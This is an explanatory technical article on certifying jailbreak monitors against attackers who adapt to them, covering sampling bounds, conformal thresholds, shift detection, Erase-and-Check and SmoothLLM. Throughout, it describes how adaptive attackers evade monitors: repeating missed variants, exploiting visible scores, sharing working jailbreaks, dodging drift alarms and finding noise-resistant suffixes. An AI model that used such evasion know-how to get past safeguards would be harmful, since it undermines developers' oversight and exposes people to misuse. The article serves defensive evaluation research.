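# Statistical safety guarantees against a red team that adapts to the certifier

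## The certifier, the red team and the claim between them

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Developers defend against jailbreaks by training the model and by adding a monitor, which is a classifier or rule that inspects prompts, outputs or outcomes and can block, flag or stop them. They test this defence with a red team, which is a group of people or programs that attack the system. The term also covers the real attackers whom the testers represent. A certifier tests the system and issues a quantitative claim about its resistance to attack.

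The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden help. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies mostly report the share of harmful requests that the attacker eventually got answered, whether the attacker tried each request once or several hundred times.

For example, an attacker might want one forbidden answer and have a program that rewrites the request in endless ways, changing the wording, spelling or framing. If the monitor misses one variant in 1,000 and the model answers whatever gets past the monitor, the true success rate of a random variant is 0.1%.

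Even measuring that rate takes care, because a judge (a person or another model) has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where α is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes. With α = 0.001, a judge that catches every success but counts 1% of failures as successes yields a measured rate of about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. From here on, we assume a perfect judge.

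### Two forms of claim

The certifier could make either of two claims about this monitor:

> With probability at least 1 − δ, a random attack from distribution D succeeds at most a fraction ε of the time.

> No attacker in class A does better than ε.

The first is a stochastic guarantee. The certifier draws test attacks from D and computes a bound from the results. δ is the chance that an unlucky draw produces a false bound, so it describes the testing procedure. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) makes the same point about certificates for event rates, which limit how often a bad system gets certified but don't give the probability that the system in hand is safe.

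Everything else depends on D. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures across large numbers of deployment queries from a much smaller test. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and their misuse experiments cover only non-adaptive adversaries. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity, but covers only attackers who submit published jailbreak prompts and do not optimise against the detector. Both works state these restrictions openly, as a certifier should, and their results apply only to traffic that meets them.

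The second claim is an adversarial guarantee, a kind of claim from computer security. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that formal security definitions in that field cover every attacker who meets some computational assumption, such as running in polynomial time. The claim involves no distribution over attacks, so its strength depends on the choice of the attacker class A, as the first claim's depended on the distribution D.

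The example monitor satisfies the first claim with ε = 0.001 if D is the output of the rewriting program. For the same monitor, ε is 1 in the second claim if A contains any attacker who submits a variant that the monitor misses. This holds even if nobody can identify that attacker in advance, because "no attacker" also covers those who succeed by luck.

### Why the order of moves matters

Whoever moves second has the advantage. A developer can build a monitor that blocks every attack on any fixed list, but if a fixed monitor misses something, an attacker can send what it misses.

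In symbols, let L(m, a) be the success rate of attack a against monitor m, and consider only monitors that let ordinary traffic through (blocking everything would be safe and useless). Then

max over a of min over m of L(m, a) ≤ min over m of max over a of L(m, a).

The attacker commits first on the left side, and the developer commits first on the right. The two sides can be as far apart as 0 and 1, because there may be a usable monitor that stops each attack even though no usable monitor stops every attack.

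Deployment follows the right-hand order, in which the developer installs a defence and attackers respond to it. A benchmark of old jailbreaks is closer to the left-hand order, because people wrote those prompts against earlier models, before the defence existed. Nasr and colleagues object to such benchmarks for this reason. Their adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

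The order can also change which defence looks better. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares two defences on Llama-3.1-8B, a self-reminder (an added instruction to behave responsibly) and spotlighting (an instruction to treat part of the prompt as data, not commands). Fixed prompts succeeded 8.0% of the time against the self-reminder and 7.0% against spotlighting, a difference well within chance. An adaptive attacker succeeded 16.3% of the time against the self-reminder and 31.3% against spotlighting. A buyer going by the fixed-prompt figures could easily have picked spotlighting, which the adaptive attacker beat almost twice as often. The adaptive figures are averages for one attacker, so they don't give an upper limit on a better attacker's success rate.

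### Static, oblivious and adaptive attackers

A static attacker draws every attempt from the same distribution, whatever the defence does, for example by running the rewriting program and sending whatever comes out. An oblivious attacker may choose the worst possible sequence of attacks but has to fix it before play begins. An adaptive attacker chooses each attempt after seeing the defence and its earlier responses.

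The last two terms have exact definitions in the theory of online learning, which studies repeated games between a learner and an adversary. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines the learner's loss in round t as a function f_t(x_1, …, x_t) of all the learner's actions so far. The adversary is oblivious if f_t depends only on the current action x_t. Even an adaptive adversary can choose all these functions before the game starts without becoming weaker, because each function already contains a response to every possible history. An attacker is therefore adaptive if its plan responds to the learner's earlier actions, whether it makes that plan before or during the game.

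The difference between oblivious and adaptive red teams hardly matters against the example monitor as it stands. The monitor is deterministic, so the worst fixed sequence repeats a single variant that the monitor misses, and every attempt succeeds.

This changes if the monitor is randomized. Suppose the operator draws a secret key on installation, and the key determines which variants the monitor misses. Each variant has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being missed. An oblivious attacker, who fixes a sequence of variants in advance, can expect 0.1% of them to get through, whatever the sequence. An adaptive attacker sends fresh variants until one passes, which takes 1,000 attempts on average, and then repeats that one. Out of 10,000 attempts, about 9,000 succeed. The 0.1% bound is correct for oblivious attackers, but the adaptive attacker's success rate is about 900 times as high.

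*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes the same breakdown in programs that summarise huge flows of data in very little memory. One classic method estimates the squared length of a data vector x. It draws a random vector s of plus and minus ones, keeps only the inner product of s and x, and squares it. The estimate is correct on average if x is independent of s. But if x has n entries of plus or minus one and the sender has matched them all to s, the estimate is n², while the true squared length is n.

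Woodruff and Zhou stress that such dependence need not come from malice, since any feedback from outputs to inputs can create it. For example, an honest user who rewords a wrongly blocked question is also adapting to the monitor.

### What the attacker can see

"Adaptive" leaves open what the attacker adapts to. Four kinds of information matter, and an attacker may have any combination of them.

| Visible to the attacker | Use against the example monitor |
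|---|---|
| The monitor's rule: code, trained weights, threshold | If there is no secret key, search a private copy for about 1,000 tries, then succeed on the first real submission |
| Its past verdicts | Search by live submission and repeat the first variant that passes |
| Its current score: how suspicious the last attempt looked, or how near a running total stands to its limit | Keep the edits that lower the score, or pause before the total reaches the limit |
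| Its random draws | Read the key and pick a missed variant at once |

Researchers classify an adversary's access in different ways. Nasr and colleagues distinguish adversaries with full access to a model's parameters and internal states, those who see its output scores, and those who see only its final output. Woodruff and Zhou distinguish a black-box adversary, who sees only outputs, from a white-box adversary, who also sees the algorithm's internal state and randomness.

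It matters whether the attacker sees the random draws before or after choosing an input. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (2022) introduced the white-box game for streaming algorithms, and *Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (2023) sets out the order of each round. The attacker picks an input, the algorithm draws fresh random bits and responds, and the attacker sees the response, the state and the bits only afterwards. If the example monitor drew a new key for every attempt, a white-box attacker would still get through only once in 1,000 tries, and a variant that had just worked would be no more likely than any other to work on the next try. An attacker who saw the new key before choosing an input would always get through. It is unclear whether anyone can build a monitor whose mistakes change with each draw in this way, since a prompt that fools one version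 of a classifier will often fool the next.

A certifier has to decide how much of its method to assume the red team can see, and cryptographers settled on an answer to this question long ago. Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La Cryptographie militaire*, gave as the second of six requirements for a military cipher that the system must not require secrecy and may fall into enemy hands without harm. By "system" he meant the tables, codebooks and devices, but not the key. An army has to hand these to many people, and any engagement in which one of them takes part could expose them to the enemy. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and extends it to any security system, whose secrets should be few and easy to replace.

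Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* builds the same assumption into its mathematics. It assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", including the probability of each key, but not which key the sender drew. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and thought it realistic in the long run because others will eventually discover the system. He also noted that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy. A deterministic monitor without a key likewise has no secrecy once its design is known.

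The monitor's trained weights are a weak match for a cryptographic key, though a developer might argue that they serve as one. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents can change the key at will, and changing a classifier's weights means retraining it. The developer can still keep the monitor secret, and doing so may well slow attackers down, but a certified number should not depend on that secrecy.

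### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001, this gives 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and about 95% after 3,000, which is not many prompts for a program to send.

The formula explains some odd comparisons in the literature. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% success for one jailbreak method, using 392 sampled responses per request, and 31% for a rival, using one. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed with probability 0.98, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

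When the independence assumption fails, the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Sending one blocked variant 3,000 times to a deterministic monitor is no better than sending it once, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

The value of p may also differ from one harmful request to another. Suppose half of all requests have p = 0.002 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.001, but after 3,000 attempts on each request, the attacker has broken about half of them, compared with 95% if every request had p = 0.001. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation by keeping attempts independent within each request and letting p follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0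 and 1. The share of unbroken requests then shrinks roughly like N^(−α) in the number of attempts N, much more slowly than the exponential decline under a single p. The exponent α depends on how many requests have a p close to zero.

The ranking of attacks may therefore change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to letters and capitals did worse than a trained generator of adversarial suffixes at first, but better by the fifteenth attempt.

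### Average, existence and effort

"The monitor stops 99.9% of attacks" is a statement about an average. People easily mistake it for a statement about whether a working attack exists, or how much work it takes to find one. In the example, the average success rate is 0.1%, working attacks certainly exist, and a blind search needs 1,000 attempts on average to find one. These quantities can change independently. If somebody posts one missed variant on a forum, the effort drops to a single attempt, but the average success rate over the rewriting program's output doesn't change.

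Red teams often try only to show that a bad behaviour can occur. As Chouldechova and colleagues say, a single example can be valuable even if nobody measures how often the behaviour occurs. Problems start when evaluators average these single successes into a success rate. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) observe that the standard protocol counts a jailbreak prompt that works once in ten tries the same as one that works all ten times. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row from the automated judge instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. That fall reflects the judge more than the attacks, since it disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts.

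Jones and colleagues track more detailed measures: the highest success probability among n queries, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance that at least one query succeeds. That chance is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), the repeated-attempt formula with a separate p for each query. The average can be low even when one query is very likely to succeed, and an attacker who can find that query has no reason to care about the average.

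An attacker's effort needs to be measured separately from whether the attack succeeds. Feng and colleagues count the attempts per request an attack needs to succeed on 95% of a set of harmful requests, and find between 223 and 484 for three pairings of attack and model. Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave effort out. They give the attacker ample computing power and test only whether the defence breaks.

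Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a cipher was strong enough if it resisted for three or four hours, because military orders soon go out of date. Kerckhoffs answered that many messages stay sensitive for longer, and that once the enemy has broken one dispatch, they can immediately read every later dispatch in the same key. A repeatable jailbreak gives an attacker the same advantage. Against the example monitor with its fixed key, the first success takes about 1,000 attempts and the second takes one. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so the second success can be on a different subject.

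## Bounds from testing a sample of attacks

A certifier can estimate the average success rate by drawing attacks from D and counting how many get through. Suppose the certifier sends 1,000 independent outputs of the rewriting program and the monitor stops all of them. The true rate could still be above zero, because the example monitor, which misses one variant in 1,000, would stop all 1,000 in 37% of such tests.

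### The bound after a clean test

The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n, as in the formula for repeated attempts. The certifier chooses a tolerated error probability δ, often 5%, and rules out every p that would make a clean result less likely than δ. The largest p left solves (1 − p)^n = δ, which gives

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.299%. If the true rate is higher than that, the certifier has less than a 5% chance of seeing a clean test and issuing a false certificate. At this confidence level, ε is approximately 3/n. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean attempts, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

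This is the zero-success case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. When k attacks succeed, the upper bound is the p at which k or fewer successes would have probability δ. One success in 1,000 attacks raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%. Statisticians call the method exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual normal approximation would give an upper bound of zero when no attack succeeds, even though a finite sample can't rule out a small success rate.

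The calculation also assumes that the certifier picked the monitor before looking at the results. A developer who tests 20 monitors on the same 1,000 attacks and ships whichever one passes has 20 chances to pass by luck. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, where they choose instructions for a monitor made from a general-purpose language model that answers "block" or "allow". They test each of N candidate instructions at error level δ/N. For 20 candidates, this raises the clean-test bound from 0.30% to 0.60%.

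Jawad and colleagues' second method rewrites the instructions in response to earlier certification results, so the search adapts to the test. To keep the bound valid, they limit the information the search receives. The search first computes a bound from training data and uses the held-out attacks only to check that bound. If the check fails, it receives a rounded figure, and it must stop after a set number of these figures. A developer can impose these limits on its own search but not on an outside attacker. Jawad and colleagues say that their bound doesn't cover adaptive adversaries or a changed mix of attacks.

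### Concentrating on what works

We can work out how quickly the bound weakens when the mix of attacks changes. Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds, and suppose its average over D is at most ε. An attacker draws from a different distribution Q, but never gives any attack more than R times the weight it has under D. Then

Σ Q(a)s(a) ≤ R · Σ D(a)s(a) ≤ Rε.

For example, suppose the testers used 13 attack strategies in equal shares, and a real attacker uses only one of them, in the same way the testers did. Then R = 13 and the 0.3% bound becomes 3.9%, which is weaker but still useful. At R = 334 the bound reaches 99.9%, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing.

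An attacker can achieve this. Against the example monitor, an attacker who sends only the missed variants, in their original proportions, has R = 1,000 and always succeeds. In the extreme case, the attacker repeats a single known success. If the rewriting program produces a million variants with equal probability, this attacker has R = 1,000,000. A technique that the testers' program could never produce has probability zero under D, so no finite R covers it.

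A certifier could publish the bound with an assumed R, but testing the monitor gives no evidence about R because R describes the attackers. The clean test does support a narrower claim, with the same 95% confidence, that an attacker who can only draw at random from D needs at least 334 attempts on average to get one success. An expert who knows which edits tend to work may need far fewer.

### Certificates for conversations

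Many jailbreaks take several turns, with each question looking fairly harmless by itself. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, certify the risk of such conversations. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, and for each one had language models write 100 milder questions related to it. For a goal about explosives, a question might ask about Alfred Nobel's work. They then built a graph for each goal, linking two questions if their meanings were similar but not nearly identical, and defined three kinds of random conversation:

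- **Random node** draws questions without regard to the links. In the main experiments, it also put a jailbreak prompt in front of a question 20% of the time.
- **Graph path** follows the links from question to question. One version forces the last question to be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive with rejection** tends to move towards the harmful goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

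For each goal and distribution, they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and computed a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. The intervals are two-sided, with an error probability of 2.5% at each end, so a clean run of 50 gives an upper bound of 7.1%, compared with 5.8% for a one-sided bound. These are the median intervals for three of the six models on the cybercrime goals:

| Model | Random node | Graph path, harmful ending | Adaptive with rejection |
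|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

Nova Premier did best, but even a perfect score on 50 conversations can't rule out an attack success rate of one in 15. For Claude Sonnet 4, the upper bound depends heavily on the distribution, even though all three distributions draw on the same questions. It is 20.5% for the random-node distribution, while the other two intervals extend up to 46.7%.

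The binomial calculation applies to the third distribution even though the attacker adapts within a conversation. The attacker always adapts according to the same random rule, so the 50 conversations are independent draws from one distribution. The resulting upper bound covers only that rule, so it would not cover an attacker who studied the 50 conversations and then changed the rule.

### Why lower bounds survive adaptation

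The lower ends of these intervals are much sturdier. An attacker who can run the testers' procedure can do at least as well as the testers did, so

best available success rate ≥ success rate under D ≥ lower bound.

The lower bound of 72.1% for DeepSeek-R1 also applies to cleverer attackers, because they can fall back on random conversations from D if they find nothing better. For a goal with that lower bound, two independent conversations give at least a 92% chance of success. An upper bound on the success rate under D does not limit cleverer attackers, because their best option may succeed far more often than D.

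This reasoning requires that the attacker can sample from D, which is easy when the testers publish their questions. The judge must not count failures as successes, since that would push the lower bound above the true rate. The developer must also leave the system unchanged. A developer who sees the test results can train the model to refuse those questions, and then the old lower bound no longer holds.

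*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes lower bounds on the probability that a single prompt gets a harmful answer. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* poses the yes-or-no question of whether a given prompt can yield a jailbreak response with likelihood above a set threshold.

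The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The model gives each branch a probability, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Nazeri and colleagues search part of the tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers they find. Any they missed could only increase the total, so the sum is certain to be a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, and no δ is needed. They steer the search with a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless responses. If the direction is a poor guide, the bound is low but still correct.

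In one experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and gave a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0 to 5.2%. For the same settings, the tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million, which proved that the model can produce a harmful answer to this prompt. But the upper bound from sampling is more than 100,000 times this lower bound, so the true probability remains very uncertain. Their test for harm was also crude, because they counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names.

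Adaptation also affects these two numbers differently. An attacker can always resend the tested prompt, and will need at most about 2.4 million attempts on average to succeed. The 5.2% upper bound covers only one exact wording, so it doesn't apply if the attacker uses another.

### Setting a threshold by split conformal prediction

So far the certifier has tested a finished monitor. Often, though, a developer has a classifier that gives each input a suspicion score but hasn't yet chosen the score at which to block. Split conformal prediction uses a sample of attacks to set this threshold and guarantees a catch rate, whatever the distribution of the scores.

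Suppose the developer has 99 calibration attacks that played no part in training the classifier, and wants to catch 95% of attacks. The method is to block everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest calibration attack. It relies on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the 99 calibration attacks and the next real attack would not change their joint distribution. The proof is short:

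1. Rank all 100 attacks by score, breaking ties at random. By exchangeability, the new attack is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places.
2. The monitor misses the new attack only if it scores below the fifth-lowest calibration attack, which puts it in one of the lowest five places.
3. The chance of that is at most 5/100, or 5%.

With n calibration attacks and a desired catch rate γ, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − γ) rounded down. The same argument works for prediction sets. A developer scores every candidate answer to a question and keeps those that pass the threshold. The resulting set contains the true answer with the chosen probability, and the share of cases in which it does is called its coverage.

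Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than the one behind Clopper–Pearson, because independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The guarantee is also weaker, because the 5% is an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With 99 independent attacks, about one sample in ten produces a threshold with a true miss rate above 8%. A Clopper–Pearson certificate accounts for unlucky samples explicitly, through δ.

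### Conf-Guard and the pool of attackers

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, apply this method to whole conversations. Their monitor scores every turn and stops the conversation once the score crosses a threshold. For calibration, they collect malicious conversations and label the turn at which each one first produces an unsafe response. They then choose the most permissive threshold that stops enough of these conversations before the attacker sees the unsafe response. If the next malicious conversation is exchangeable with the calibration ones, the attacker sees an unsafe response with probability at most 1 − γ.

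Conf-Guard was tested on conversations in which an automated attacker used 13 multi-turn strategies on 10 topics, and on conversations built from human red teaming. The tests showed no violations of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, setting and underlying classifier.

The guarantee doesn't cover harmless conversations, so a monitor that stops everything would satisfy it. A developer also needs to know how many harmless conversations the monitor would stop. When Zhang and colleagues allowed it to stop 5% of them, 12.5% of attacks still succeeded on one machine-written dataset and 47.2% on one based on human attacks. In both cases the target model had instructions to put compliance ahead of safety, so stopping attacks depended mostly on the monitor.

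Zhang and colleagues argue that exchangeability is a milder assumption than it looks, because it has to hold only between conversations, not between the turns within one. If a developer picks red teamers at random from a finite pool, the conversations are exchangeable even when each red teamer adapts freely during a conversation. This is correct, and it makes the guarantee stronger than one based on fixed prompts. But real attackers don't come from the developer's pool. They arrive after the developer has set the threshold, and they can tell each other what worked.

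Suppose one attacker finds a conversation that the monitor never stops and posts it online. Every copy of that attack then lands among the lowest places in the ranking. Step 1 of the proof fails because a new attack is no longer equally likely to land at any place in the ranking. The monitor misses 100% of the copied attacks, and the calibration data do not show this.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows a mild version of the problem. They calibrated on 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested on the other three. The guarantee held in most cases but failed in some, for example when the monitor used the classifier LlamaPromptGuard 2. This result is encouraging but limited, because the three strategies were already public and nobody had designed them to beat Conf-Guard. The experiment also used the same recorded conversations for every classifier, so the attacks could not respond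 to a particular monitor's decisions.

### An attack that arrives after calibration

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested an attacker who acts after calibration. They studied wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, but the guarantee rests on the same assumption. They calibrated prediction sets to 90% coverage while four open models answered questions alone. When they showed the models the same questions with a fabricated discussion in which other AI systems all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%.

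Coverage fell much more on some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su tested a predictor that pooled the four models. On questions where it had little confidence but its prediction sets still mostly covered the answer, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. An attacker can find such questions without knowing the correct answers. One simulated attacker targeted the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence, and coverage on them fell from 92% to 52%. Overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, which an operator who watched the average could easily overlook.

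The damage can affect decisions in systems that act on their own when the prediction set contains a single answer and otherwise pass the question to a person. Such a system would have acted on the wrong answer for 12% of the questions where the false discussion turned the pooled predictor's top answer from right to wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, the figure was 71%.

### Recalibration and shift detection

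A defender of these methods might reply that the operator should watch for changes in the traffic and recalibrate when they appear. If attack methods change slowly and don't respond to the monitor, each recalibration does approximately restore the guarantee until the next change.

When Hu and Su recalibrated on data from the attacked condition, coverage returned to 90%, and coverage on the vulnerable questions rose from 47% to 84%. However, the prediction sets grew from an average of 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. A system that acts only on single answers then acted on 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% before the attack, and passed the rest to a person. The operator would also need labelled examples of the attack in advance. The recalibrated guarantee applies only to that attack, and the attacker can switch to another afterwards.

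Another option is to keep the old calibration data and reweight them. Each case gets a weight equal to the density ratio, which is how much more common such cases are in the new traffic than in the old. If the ratios are right, coverage returns. Hu and Su show that this fails against their attack because the questions are the same before and after, so every ratio is 1 and the reweighting changes nothing. Counting the fabricated discussion as part of the input doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can rewrite the discussion after seeing the defender's estimate, leaving no fixed new distribution to estimate. Methods that keep adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive don't need exchangeability, but they provide a different guarantee.

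Reweighting is unreliable even without an opponent. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) calibrated four safety classifiers to roughly 90% coverage on harmless prompts and then tested them on harmful ones. On paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage for the open classifier Llama Guard 3 fell from 89% to about 18%, and reweighting raised it by only 1.5 percentage points. The best result came from a smaller DeBERTa-based classifier, whose coverage fell from 91% to about 40% before reweighting raised it to about 79%. These drops exaggerate the effect of new wording because the prompts also changed from all harmless to all harmful.

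The reweighting failed for the other three classifiers. It used thousands of numbers from inside each classifier (768 in one case), enough for a simple model to separate old traffic from new perfectly, so every calibration case got the same minimum weight. Compressing the numbers to 32 raised Llama Guard's coverage on public jailbreak prompts from 55.5% to 88.5%. Leong didn't test whether this fix also works on the other kinds of shift.

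Leong had more success detecting the shift, by comparing the latest scores with a reference sample and raising an alarm when the two distributions differed too much. In 86.8% of 800 trials, the alarm came after the switch and a matching stream with no switch triggered no alarm. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was about 40 prompts. However, the detector mostly missed attacks optimised against the classifier it monitored, because the classifier scored them like ordinary safe traffic.

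*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for attack methods that were absent from calibration. For each prompt, the detector computes how unusual the prompt would be under each known method. It averages this evidence over the last 10 prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-fitting known method fits badly three times in a row. It detected 45.8% of unseen sources. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%, but old traffic can affect its results for longer. With either detector added, an existing guardrail flagged 7 to 10 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded.

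That is a real gain for a small addition. But the analysis assumes that prompts are independent draws from one source until the attacker switches to another. An attacker who knows the rule can mix old and new methods so that the evidence never builds up. The alarm also needs three high readings in a row, so one or two prompts can never set it off, and someone who has copied a working jailbreak from a forum needs only one.

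## Certificates that hold for every attack, under stated assumptions

An upper bound from a sample of attacks fails when the attacker uses attacks that were rare or absent in the sample. A certifier can avoid this by defining a set of attacks and proving that the monitor stops every one of them. Most certificates of this type for language models assume that the attacker makes a limited edit to a plain harmful request.

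### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a defense against attackers who append a string of tokens to a harmful request. Automated searches can produce such suffixes, which often look like gibberish. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the model's gradients to choose the tokens.

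The Erase-and-Check defence needs a filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, Erase-and-Check blocks the prompt.

The theorem is that if the filter flags a request P, Erase-and-Check blocks P followed by any suffix of at most d tokens. The proof takes three steps:

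1. Let the suffix have j tokens, where j is at most d.
2. One of the versions leaves out exactly the last j tokens, so this version is P.
3. The filter flags P, so Erase-and-Check blocks the prompt.

The theorem holds however the attacker found the suffix, so it covers attackers who know the code, the filter's weights and d. If the filter is random, the same argument shows that Erase-and-Check blocks the attacked prompt at least as often as the filter flags P.

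The certifier now only has to measure how often the filter flags plain harmful requests, which is an ordinary sampling problem. On AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, Kumar and colleagues report a rate of 92% for the language model Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a small classifier that they trained on prompts from the same benchmark. These figures cover every short suffix, but they are averages over requests, so an attacker who can choose the request can pick one that the filter tends to miss even without a suffix.

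The guarantee also forces Erase-and-Check to block some safe prompts. If the filter flags "How do I make a bomb", Erase-and-Check must also block "How do I make a bomb shelter", because it can't distinguish "shelter" from an attacker's suffix. This seems to be a modest problem in practice. With d = 20, 97% of safe prompts got through with the Llama 2 filter and 98% with DistilBERT.

The larger problem is the number of filter runs. For a 100-token prompt and d = 20, the suffix version needs 21. If the attacker may insert one block of tokens anywhere, the defence has to erase each possible block in turn, which takes about 2,000 runs. If the attacker may scatter 20 tokens through the prompt, the defence has to erase every subset of up to 20 tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^20. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions, which still caught over 90% of GCG prompts. But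 the theorem no longer applies, because the sample may leave out the one version that equals P.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds on the observation that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix can bring its success rate below 1%. The defense makes N copies of the prompt, changes M random characters in each, and gets a response to every copy. A judge decides which responses are jailbroken. If more than half are, the defense returns one of the jailbroken responses. Otherwise, it returns one of the others.

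The guarantee assumes that the attack suffix S is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails for every suffix that differs from S in at least k characters and works for every suffix that differs in fewer. Robey and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption and use it to choose N and M.

Let α be the probability that the noise neutralises the attack in one copy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a 2025 text that reprints the proof, treats the N copies as N flips of a biased coin that lands heads with probability α. SmoothLLM succeeds if at least half of the flips are heads, so

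defence probability = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The attack fails in a copy if at least k of the M changed characters fall inside the suffix. For a prompt of m characters whose suffix has s characters,

α = Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k to the smaller of M and s.

This leaves out the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character.

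For example, suppose SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a 240-character prompt, including a 100-character suffix, and changes 24 characters in each copy. On average, ten of the changes in each copy fall inside the suffix. If k = 6, α is 0.978. The jailbreak gets through only if it survives in at least six of the ten copies, which happens about once in 44 million calls.

Now suppose the attacker finds a sturdier suffix with k = 13. Then α drops to 0.138, and SmoothLLM stops the attack only 0.7% of the time. A single noisy copy without a vote would have stopped it 14% of the time. The vote helps when α is above one half and hurts when α is well below it. The certifier can calculate the defence probability for any k, but k depends on the attacker's suffix, and the attacker can search for one with a higher k.

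### A weaker condition on the suffix

The k-unstable condition is also stricter than it looks, because it requires every suffix of the same length that differs from the attack suffix in k or more places to fail. An attacker can disprove it by finding two working suffixes that far apart.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, show that it also fails for a more ordinary reason. They measured how often GCG attacks on Llama 2 still worked after i random character swaps. The success rate followed the curve 0.292e^(−0.376i) + 0.013, which falls quickly but levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero.

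They replace the condition with a probabilistic one. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if a noisy copy with at least k changed suffix characters produces a jailbreak with probability at most ε. The chance α of neutralising the attack in one copy is then at least (1 − ε) times the sum given above. Their fitted curve drops below 5% at six changes, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. In the example, α is at least 0.929 and the jailbreak gets through at most once in about 48,000 calls, roughly 900 times as often as under the strict condition.

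However, the 5% comes from a curve that averages over many suffixes, and the result depends on how survival varies among them. If every suffix survives the noise 5% of the time, the vote stops nearly all of them. But if 5% of suffixes always survive and the others never do, the vote is useless against that 5%, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it. The condition has to hold for the particular suffix the attacker sends, and an average over other suffixes can't establish that.

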